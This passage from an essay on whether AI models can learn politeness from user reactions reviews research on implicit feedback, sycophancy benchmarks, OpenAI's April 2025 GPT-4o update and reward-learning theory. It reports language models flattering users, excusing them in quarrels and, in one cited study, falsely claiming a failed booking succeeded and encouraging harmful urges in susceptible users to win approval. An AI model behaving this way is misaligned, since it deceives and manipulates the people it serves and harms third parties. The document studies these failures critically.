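Selecting messages that would get any reply made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking people into answering. Selecting for long replies also made it less friendly, yet crowdworkers preferred these messages overall by the widest margin, so a chatbot's overall preference score can rise even as it becomes less friendly. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages and reduced unfriendly ones, but it did not make the chatbot more sincere.

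Some of these differences may be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each is based on about 200 messages. If so, the rise in unfriendly messages from 9 to 12.5 per cent amounts to seven messages, while the fall in controversial ones from 34 to 17 per cent is less likely to be due to chance. That fall may not be an improvement, though. As Pang and colleagues point out, a chatbot that avoids controversial messages may also avoid serious conversations about injustice or a user's bad day.

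They also tried to predict whether a message would make the user angry or disgusted, but the classifier was right only about 55 per cent of the time on test data. The low accuracy matters for learning manners because anger and disgust are among the clearest signs that someone has behaved badly.

### From a complaint to a training example

More recent methods change the language model instead of choosing among its drafts. The first step is to find the messages that contain feedback, usually with another language model. Liu and colleagues tested this on 109 conversations they had labelled by hand. When GPT-4o-mini marked a message as feedback, it was right 61 per cent of the time, and it found only 36 per cent of the feedback. Two people labelled the same conversations for about half of the set, and they agreed substantially, but far from perfectly, so some messages are ambiguous to human readers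 too.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, started from WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 conversations from WildChat that other researchers had labelled with GPT-4. GPT-4 had learned the signs of satisfaction from conversations in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, so the method still depends on some explicit ratings. It found dissatisfaction in about 12 per cent of the conversations and satisfaction in about 5 per cent. DRIFT uses the more plentiful complaints as follows:

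1. Take a reply that a user complained about, and treat it as the rejected reply.
2. Show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, ask it for a better reply, and treat the result as the preferred one.
3. Train the model to favour the preferred reply over the rejected one.
4. Write new preferred replies with the improved model and repeat.

Before this, the model trains on 491 conversations in which a user was dissatisfied at first and satisfied after a revision.

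The third step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

loss = −ln σ(β·[ln(p⁺/q⁺) − ln(p⁻/q⁻)])

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model being trained gives the preferred and the rejected reply, and q⁺ and q⁻ are the same probabilities for a fixed earlier copy. β sets how much a change in these probabilities counts, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, the ratios p⁺/q⁺ and p⁻/q⁻ are both 1 and the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles p⁺ and halves p⁻, then with β = 1 the loss falls to −ln σ(ln 4) = −ln 0.8 = 0.22.

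The model writes new preferred replies in each round because it learns little from two replies that are nearly the same. The researchers pair each new reply with a real failure, aiming to keep the two different as the model improves.

Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the larger model's score rose from 55.08 to 58.37. Its win rate rose from 36.65 to 48.76 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares its answers with those of a reference model.

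Much of the second gain seems to come from longer answers. After a correction for length, the same model's win rate rose only from 43.58 to 45.42 per cent, slightly below the 45.78 per cent it had reached after the initial training on 491 conversations. Another version of DRIFT, trained on more complaints, reached 47.46 per cent.

It is also unclear how much the users' complaints contributed. The procedure worked about as well on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the replies and no user had complained. When Wang and colleagues had the model write the preferred replies without seeing the complaint, the results changed little. DRIFT therefore shows that a reply a user disliked can serve as a useful bad example, but not that the model learned much from what the user said about it.

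### Scoring the same reply in hindsight

Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own later judgement, makes direct use of what the user said. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a language model can often correct a reply once it has read the user's objection. They therefore have the model score its original reply twice, once as it was and once with the user's next message added to the request. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the reply, they calculate

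A = ln [P(token | conversation, next message) / P(token | conversation)]

where both probabilities also take into account the earlier tokens of the reply. If A is negative, the token looks worse in hindsight, and training makes it less likely. If A is positive, training makes it more likely. The sum over all tokens is the log-ratio of the whole reply's probability with and without the next message.

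In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model originally gave YES a probability of 0.7 and the comma after it 0.6. With the objection added to its input, it gives YES 0.77 and the comma 0.06. Then A is ln(0.77/0.7) = 0.10 for YES and ln(0.06/0.6) = −2.30 for the comma. Training leaves the answer almost unchanged but makes the model much less likely to continue after it. A simple penalty for the whole reply would have penalized YES too.

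This is credit assignment within a single reply, and it relies on the model's understanding of the objection instead of when the objection came. That understanding also helps the model discount reactions unrelated to the system's behaviour. In another example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The second message is unrelated to the email, and the values of A are close to zero. An assistant that learned from timing alone had no way to discount an unrelated reaction, such as the one caused by the fishbone.

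Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealized assumptions about users and the model, the total log-ratio equals the user's hidden reward for the reply minus a normalizing term. This result connects the method to the earlier model of reactions as noisy choices. Real users may not satisfy the assumptions, however.

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies that a user then responded to. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, for example, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1, but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult maths and coding requests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead of ones rich in feedback, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly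 on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval but got slightly worse at maths and coding.

They also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's answers beat the original model's over 85 per cent of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model adapted again. However, another language model simulated these users and judged the answers, and simulated users complain reliably and clearly, unlike a tactful host.

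The method needs a next message, so the model learns nothing from a user who leaves without replying. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 WildFeedback conversations had no follow-up, and the researchers left them out. Some of those users probably had what they needed, and others may have given up. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to push the model towards harmful behaviour.

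### Praise for the wrong things

Liu and colleagues found that feedback reveals a lot about users but is a noisy training signal. For example, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers read these conversations, they found that users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A system that learned to seek such praise would learn to answer requests it should refuse.

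For training, they therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to requests that had led to complaints. In one version it saw the complaint, and in the other it saw only the original request. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 such answers at a time. These are the results for requests from WildChat:

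| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| Written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, where the requests are longer and more complex. On WildBench, models trained on answers to random requests did better than models trained on answers to requests that had led to complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

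Another result supports this explanation. A scoring model given only the original request from the other set of logs rated the answer written with the complaint above the one written without it 19 per cent of the time. When it was also given the complaint, this rose to 48 per cent. If a user asks for a chart and then for a label on the y-axis, an answer that includes the label suits her, but a model trained on many such answers may start adding things that other users never wanted. It is similarly difficult to tell whether one host's reaction reflects a norm or only that host's sensitivity.

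These results do not contradict the gains from self-distillation, because the researchers used different models, tests and ways of learning. Nobody in these studies compared the methods directly. The results do show that a model can learn the wrong general lesson even from a clear complaint.

### What users think but don't type

Chat logs don't include the thoughts users keep to themselves. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people to record their thoughts while using a chatbot for tasks they chose themselves, without showing the thoughts to the chatbot. The dataset contains 2,155 conversations between 1,058 people and 20 language models, with 10,174 thoughts. Some are reasons for sending a message, and others are reactions to a reply.

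An inexperienced traveller preparing for a conference trip thought the chatbot's checklist was generic and didn't address the conference, but her next message only asked for a more structured breakdown. Such omissions were typical. A language model rated how much of each private reaction the user's next message conveyed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it), and the average was 2.00. Three leading models then tried to infer the reactions from the conversation, usually including the next message. Their guesses averaged 2.54 for similarity to the reactions people had written, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap.

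Most private reactions (72 per cent) were approving. But users' private thoughts revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while their messages in the same conversations revealed 450. Users mostly went on to extend or build on the task whatever their reaction. Continuing a conversation is therefore poor evidence that a user liked the last reply, which is a problem for BlenderBot's simplest proxy.

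Jin and colleagues also tested whether the thoughts were useful for training. They had a model rewrite unsatisfactory replies, guided by either the users' messages or their thoughts, and trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer the rewrites. On Arena-Hard, a test of instruction following, Qwen's style-corrected win rate rose from 22.5 per cent to 43.6 per cent with messages and 48.1 per cent with thoughts. The extra 4.5 points may come from better information about what was wrong or from having more than twice as many cases.

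The researchers acknowledge that people who know they must write down their thoughts may form sharper opinions than they otherwise would. Users may also have kept quiet because they were in a hurry, not out of tact. Still, the study provides the kind of separate record of users' thoughts that a system would need to calibrate how it interprets a tactful host, though keeping that record takes deliberate effort from users.

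### Helpfulness and appropriateness

Most of these studies measured whether answers were helpful, were correct or followed instructions. An answer can follow instructions and still be inappropriate, as when a user asks for a blunt email telling a colleague that his mother's funeral is no excuse for a late report, and the model writes it.

Of these studies, the BlenderBot experiment tested social behaviour most directly, because the researchers checked whether messages were unfriendly, controversial or insincere. But GPT-3.5 judged the messages, not the people in the conversations, and friendliness suits some situations better than others. Wang and colleagues checked that DRIFT did not make models more toxic or easier to talk into harmful answers. These checks rule out some gross misconduct, but a model that passes them can still be tactless.

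One of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples comes closer to a norm that depends on the situation. A user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" in the original draft get strongly negative values. The researchers say the model will learn to write more formally when the user needs help with work emails. But the example shows only which words the training would discourage. To know whether the model had learned what is appropriate, we would also have to check that it still used "Hey" in emails to the user's friends.

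Even a model that passed this test would have learned mainly from the user's reactions, including when it wrote emails, speeches and jokes meant for other people. Most chat logs record only the user. If a colleague finds her email insulting, he may complain to her or say nothing, but his reaction doesn't appear in the conversation where the model wrote it.

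## Why winning approval is different from being polite

According to premise 4, behaviour that earns good reactions is polite. Suppose a woman shows a language model her speech for her sister's wedding, which includes a joke about the groom's divorce that will embarrass him. The model can tell her that the opening is lovely but the joke may hurt the groom, or that the speech is perfect. Suppose also that the tactful, true reply pleases 55 per cent of the users who ask such questions, and the flattering, false one pleases 80 per cent.

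If a pleased user counts as 1 and any other user as 0, the honest reply averages 0.55 and the flattering reply 0.80. A system that learns from these reactions will therefore learn to flatter. Better cameras and more data would only make it more confident, because it hasn't misread a face or credited a reaction to the wrong action. But the flattering reply isn't polite by the four conditions set out earlier. It doesn't take the groom's standing into account, and it protects the woman's standing only until she gives the speech.

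### If users find out

Suppose that 60 per cent of the flattered users later realize that their speech was bad, and that each disappointment counts as −1. The average reward for flattery is then

0.80 − 0.60·v·γᵗ

where v is the share of these disappointments that the system sees, t is the number of days until they happen, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The honest reply still earns 0.55.

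| What the system sees | Calculation | Flattery earns |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first reaction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Every disappointment, at full weight | 0.80 − 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A quarter of them, at full weight | 0.80 − 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Every one, after 21 days, with γ = 0.9 | 0.80 − 0.60·0.109 | 0.73 |

The honest reply does better only in the second row. Few people return to a chatbot after a wedding to report that nobody laughed, and a system that receives such a report still has to connect it to a reply it gave three weeks earlier. Designers can ask users for these late reports and give them more weight.

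Even then, the feedback rewards the system for not getting caught in a falsehood as well as for being honest. It could say that the speech "has real warmth", which silence from the wedding guests wouldn't disprove. Later feedback works best against false statements that users can check.

### Too much care for one person's face

Sycophancy means telling people what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Researchers first measured it by checking whether a model would agree with a user's false statement, such as a wrong answer to a factual question. That method doesn't work for the wedding speech, because there is no established correct opinion of the speech to compare the model's answer with.

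Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, therefore defined a social form of sycophancy, the excessive preservation of the user's face. A model can protect a user's positive face by excusing what she did, and her negative face by withholding a correction that she needs. Their test, ELEPHANT, compares models' replies to requests for personal advice with replies that people wrote. In its first version, another language model checked 3,027 such requests for four behaviours, with these average results for eight models:

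| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or speaks indirectly | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not of changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's description of the problem | 90% | 60% |

The fifth measure used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models excused the poster in 42 per cent of cases where the forum had blamed them. When one poster described leaving bags of rubbish on a tree branch after finding no bins in a park, GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was commendable.

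*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) lists validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy as the four dimensions of the current test. Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. To measure it, the researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and retold each from the other party's point of view. A model counts as sycophantic if it judges both tellers not at fault. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the current test on three open models, whose averages across four of the test's other scores were between 74 and 87 per cent.

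These scores partly measure courtesy. Hedging is a standard form of negative politeness in Brown and Levinson's theory, and Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to take polite advice. Many of the human replies were also top-voted comments on Reddit, where bluntness is popular, so a large gap in indirectness may show only that the models are more polite than Reddit users. It is harder to excuse a model that tells both parties to a quarrel that they did nothing wrong, although this is sometimes true.

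### How much praise is too much?

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured excess against the situation instead of against an average human reply. They subtract the praise that a contribution warrants, W, from the praise the model gave, P, and count any remainder as excess:

excess = max(0, P − W), with W = α·σ(β₀ + β₁·(V − E))

V is the quality of the contribution and E is the quality one would expect from that person, both on a scale from 0 to 1. As before, σ gives a value between 0 and 1. The researchers fitted α, β₀ and β₁ to human judgements.

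Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve an easy sum, so V is 1 for each, but E is 0.2 for the child and 0.98 for the engineer. With made-up settings of α = 1, β₀ = −2 and β₁ = 4, the child's answer warrants praise of 0.77 and the engineer's 0.13. A "Great work!" worth 0.6 is then fine for the child but 0.47 more than the engineer's answer warrants.

By this measure, 15.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies and 12 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained excessive praise. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Claude's was 0.3 per cent in chemistry and 41.9 per cent in moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4's was 53.9 per cent. In one test, a teacher offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and Claude called it poetic.

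Manners are more like moral reasoning than chemistry in this respect, because there is no answer key for identifying flattery. People also disagree about what praise someone deserves. Two experienced teachers who labelled the replies agreed only moderately with each other, and somewhat less with the researchers.

A model may also defer more to the user as a conversation goes on. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 requests for advice about romantic relationships, then followed each reply with a standard question such as "Are you sure?". In their second replies, both models accepted the user's premises and endorsed the user's moral position more often, though Gemini's moral endorsement rose much less. The question gave the models no new facts, so they had no good reason to shift. The language models that scored the replies often disagreed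 with people about whether a reply had accepted the user's premises, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

### Training on thumbs

If users like flattery, training a model on their approval should make it flatter them more. To test how far this could go, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played the users. After each round of training, the updated model held new conversations and received new ratings.

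In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. Users rated it badly if it admitted the failure, and they couldn't see the booking system, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges such as drug use or violence, and approved of replies that encouraged those urges. The model at first gave almost entirely sensible advice, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the urges.

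Most real users would not reward such encouragement, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible, giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

This would hardly show in average approval. If harmful encouragement raised approval among the susceptible 2 per cent of users from, say, 30 to 90 per cent, approval among all users would rise by 1.2 percentage points (0.02 × 60), which a developer would probably welcome.

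Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the change. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the manipulation. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes the trained model's manipulation became subtler.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers wrote the hints that marked users as susceptible, and real people's weaknesses may be harder to recognize. But real conversations are also longer and reveal more about the user.

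### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

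By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

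The new reward did not have to outweigh the main one for this to happen. In a made-up example, the honest reply about the wedding speech gets 1 from the main reward and 0.55 from the thumbs reward, while the flattering reply gets 0.9 and 0.80. The flattering reply scores higher overall once the thumbs reward has more than about 29 per cent of the weight.

OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its general tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision.

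OpenAI's account mentions thumbs ratings in the training and several kinds of evidence in the trial:

| Evidence | Kind of feedback | Use in the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Explicit | Training, and the trial before release |
| Choice between two replies | Explicit | The trial before release |
| Usage patterns | Implicit | The trial before release |

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation of the episode, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the trial had preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The reporters conclude that the company gave these measures more weight than the testers' unease.

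This fits OpenAI's statement that its trials look at usage patterns, so it is credible that return visits influenced the release. Neither source shows how much those visits counted compared with users' stated preferences, and neither claims that OpenAI trained the model on them. But a company that picks the candidate people return to most often is also selecting for approval. BlenderBot's developers did much the same when they selected messages for getting a reply and got more unfriendly ones.

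Users in the trial had liked the new version, but many complained loudly after the release. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Perhaps compliments that please a user in private look absurd once thousands of people compare theirs. After the complaints, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but this did not remove all the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described that version as too sycophantic as well.

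### Flattery from imitation

Yang and colleagues tested whether users' preferences are to blame for sycophancy in general, as the April update might suggest. They studied OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three models whose developers had published copies from each stage of training, and gave every copy three tests of sycophancy, including ELEPHANT.

On ELEPHANT, the models scored 41 to 53 per cent after learning to predict text, and 75 to 84 per cent after then learning to imitate example answers. The next stage, training on preferences, raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, sycophancy fell or stayed the same.

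The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because these developers used curated sets of preferences rather than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chatbot's users. But it is a problem for the plan of starting with a language model's knowledge of manners and letting a household's reactions adjust it. If the model already flatters people and they like it, their reactions will not correct the flattery.

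### What flattery does to a quarrel

A flattering reply may harm people besides the groom. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how such replies affect the people who receive them. They first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

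In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom the Reddit forum had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where willingness to repair was 28 per cent lower in one experiment and 21 per cent lower in the other.

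Participants nevertheless preferred the chatbot that took their side. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated its replies 9 per cent better and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. They described it as objective and fair about as often as other participants described the chatbot that disagreed with them that way. A system that learned from their ratings or return visits would learn to take people's side.

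The comparison somewhat exaggerates the harm of flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A tactful friend would not talk that way, and some of the difference may come from people becoming more conciliatory after being scolded. None of the experiments included a neutral reply or one that divided the blame. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not whether they later apologized.

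In the first experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the replies as well as the content. Replies that took the user's side made people feel more right and less willing to make amends, but a warm, informal tone made no reliable difference to either. A model can therefore be friendly to the woman with the wedding speech and still tell her about the joke.

### Who and what the reaction leaves out

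One person's reaction at one moment doesn't fully capture politeness, which concerns more people over a longer time. When the woman asks for advice, the groom isn't there to react. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in a conflict, and that person's point of view, less often than the non-sycophantic one did.

The paired posts in ELEPHANT show the same problem. Suppose Anna and Ben each tell a chatbot about their quarrel. If it assures each of them that the other is to blame, both react well. Only someone who saw both conversations would know that it had been unfair to both.

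Bystanders are easy to overlook. If the assistant at the dinner party compliments the host's cooking and adds that it's better than what her brother served last week, the host may laugh, while her brother, two seats away, may politely hide his reaction. A system that learns only from its owner's reactions will repeat the compliment. A system that averages everyone's reactions will also repeat it if the other guests laugh, because the brother's reaction counts no more than anyone else's, even though his standing was at stake.

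The user's later judgement is missing too. Return visits don't reliably supply it. People presumably return to what serves them well, but they also return to what harms them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who came back to ChatGPT for many hours every day, and for whom it became an echo chamber in 2025. Their newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Such reports can't show how often this happens or how far the chatbot caused it, but anyone measuring satisfaction by daily use would have counted these people as satisfied.

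People don't always disapprove of an agreeable machine later, either. Fortune (2026) reported that users protested when OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold. By then the criticism of GPT-4o was well known. The users may have valued its warmth rather than its flattery, and nobody can tell which from a count of daily users.

### People learn manners from approval too

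A defender of the proposal can reply that the same is true of people. A child says "thank you" because her parents smile when she does, and nobody thinks her courtesy as an adult is fake for that reason. If approval can make a child polite, it is unfair to assume it can't do the same for a machine.

The reply is right that a habit's origin doesn't determine whether it is polite, but what the habit depends on now does. A woman who learned her manners from approval can still warn a friend about the joke in her wedding speech, knowing that the friend will sulk. She gives up some approval for the sake of the groom and her friend. A system whose only reward is the user's immediate reaction has no reason to do this, so if it tells the truth, it does so because the truth happens to please the user.

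Parents also don't approve of everything that pleases them. A mother may enjoy a compliment from her son and still tell him off for flattering her before asking for money. She judges what he was doing rather than how it made her feel. Users could do the same when they give thumbs ratings, and some surely do. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A better reply for the defender is that a system can use reactions without trying to maximize approval. It can treat a reaction as evidence about what people find appropriate, as in the earlier calculations with the host's wince, and choose its behaviour on other grounds. Approval of flattery is then only weak evidence. Suppose that 90 per cent of users with a good speech are pleased to be told it is perfect, and so are 80 per cent of users with a bad one. If the system starts with a 50 per cent probability that a speech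 is good, a pleased user should raise that probability only to 53 per cent.

This version of the proposal avoids the problem in the opening example, but it needs more than people's reactions. Somebody has to tell the system that flattery pleases people however good or bad their speech was, and that the groom's feelings matter even though he never reacts. There are also formal limits on what a system can infer about people's wishes from their behaviour.

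Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands. It is closest to true when the person reacting is the one whose face is at stake and can see what the system did. A good reaction is then decent evidence of politeness, provided the system did not choose its behaviour to get that reaction.

### What keeps people from becoming flatterers

Most people like approval, but most of them still don't flatter everyone they meet. Witnesses, reputation, long relationships and the personal downsides of flattery hold them back. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares human and AI sycophancy on related points, which helps to show which of these restraints a machine lacks.

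People often flatter each other in front of an audience. Colleagues who hear someone gush over the boss's mediocre idea may roll their eyes, which gives the flatterer a reason to hold back next time. Usually nobody else sees a conversation with a chatbot. A developer could have other people or another model review a sample of conversations, and let a reviewer's complaint outweigh the user's pleasure. But the reviewers would have to read private conversations, which users may reasonably refuse to allow. To avoid this, the developer can have them review the model's responses to invented quarrels, each told to the model once from each side.

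Reputation restrains flattery through a wider group of people. If a teacher calls every essay brilliant, her pupils compare marks and soon stop valuing her praise. Chatbot users rarely compare the compliments they receive, though they did in April 2025, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days. Regular published tests of sycophancy could give a model a reputation without a scandal. Reputation is probably the easiest restraint to provide, but it acts on the company that makes the model, and it affects the model's behaviour only if the company changes the training or stops selling the flattering version.

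In a long relationship, people often find out later whether their praise was deserved. Someone who tells a friend that his wedding speech is perfect will eventually hear how it went. Du and colleagues point out that relational history also limits how people flatter, whereas a chatbot's flattery has no such history. A chatbot could keep a record of its advice and ask the user a month later how things went. After the April update, OpenAI said that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. But memory alone is not enough. A model that remembers what a user likes to hear can flatter her more precisely, and OpenAI also found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

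Flattery can hurt the flatterer, and this restraint is the hardest to reproduce in a language model. A friend who praised the speech has to sit through it, and may lose the woman's trust, which he needs because he will want her honest opinion one day. A language model will never need her opinion in return. Designers can subtract points from its reward when a user reports that its advice went wrong, and this may well change what it does. But the penalty applies only to failures that someone reports, whereas the friend sees the groom's disappointment for himself.

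These restraints also fail among people, especially where one person holds power over another, as when courtiers flattered kings. An assistant that its owner can switch off or replace is in some ways closer to a courtier than to a friend, and Du and colleagues note that people respond well to flattery from a computer even when they recognize it as insincere. More feedback from the king did little to improve courtiers' behaviour, and a king who wanted the truth had to protect the people who told it. The equivalent protection for an assistant is a reward that does not fall when an honest answer displeases its owner.

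## What can be guaranteed about politeness and trust

If an assistant's reward doesn't fall when its honesty displeases its owner, the assistant has less reason to flatter her. She may still want a guarantee that it will be polite to her guests. Such a guarantee could mean several things.

A guarantee of politeness could mean that the assistant is polite on average in familiar situations. The people affected could check this by judging a random sample of its actions. If they find 95 per cent of 400 actions polite, the true share is probably within about two percentage points of that. But an average doesn't show how the failures are distributed, and all 20 may have hurt the same guest.

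A guarantee of politeness could mean that the assistant is never grossly rude. If each interaction has the same probability p of a gross offence, the probability of n interactions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 interactions without an offence. At 20 interactions a day, one household would take about four years to supply them. A company could collect them from 1,000 households in two days, but the rate of offences in an unusual household might be much higher. Even a perfect record shows only that gross rudeness is rare. To claim that it never happens, we would need a mechanism that prevents it and evidence that the mechanism works.

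Or it could mean that the assistant is polite for the right reasons, so that its behaviour depends on people's standing and freedom and not just on their reactions. Ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence of this, because a system that only avoids disapproval would behave just as well wherever people show disapproval. Better evidence would come from how the system behaves when someone's standing is at stake but nobody will react, and perhaps from studying how it reaches its decisions.

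### One wince, opposite wishes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer about a person's wishes even if it could predict her behaviour perfectly. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many combinations produce the same behaviour:

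| What the host wants | How her wants affect her behaviour | When the assistant reads her message aloud |
|---|---|---|
| That it stops | She winces at what she dislikes | She winces |
| That it continues | She winces at what she likes | She winces |
| Nothing in particular | She winces at messages whatever she wants | She winces |

Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. More observations don't help, since the observer can already predict everything the host does.

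Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both makes the program only slightly longer, so the explanation that the host wants the opposite is about as simple as the correct one. The explanation that she wants nothing is simpler still, because it describes only her behaviour and leaves out her wishes. This part of the argument is less rigorous, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

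They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot get from observation alone. For a dinner party, one such assumption is that people usually wince at what they dislike. This rules out the second row of the table, and hardly anyone would dispute it. But somebody has to supply it, and it will be wrong for some people, just as the assumption that smiles show pleasure was wrong for the host who smiles when embarrassed. Asking the host what she wants doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because speech is behaviour too, and the system still has to assume that she usually means what she says.

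### Two rules that fit every dinner

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards an assistant cannot tell apart, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how people's reactions depend on their wishes.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, we can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step, where s is the situation before the step, s′ is the situation after it, and Φ assigns a number to each situation. Over a long series of steps, these additions cancel out except for −Φ of the first situation. Every course of action from the same starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best.

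Ambiguity is more serious where the system has no feedback. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between possible courses of events leave the reward completely open for events that cannot happen in the learning environment. A similar problem arises when something could happen but nobody has yet reacted to it. Consider two rules that an assistant might learn from dinners at which the host was always present and always winced when it revealed a private message:

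- Rule A: do not reveal private messages.
- Rule B: do not reveal private messages where someone will wince.

Written as a reward, each rule subtracts 1 when the assistant breaks it. One evening, while the host is upstairs putting her children to bed, Tom, alone at the table, asks the assistant what her sister wrote. Suppose answering a guest's question is worth 0.3 in itself.

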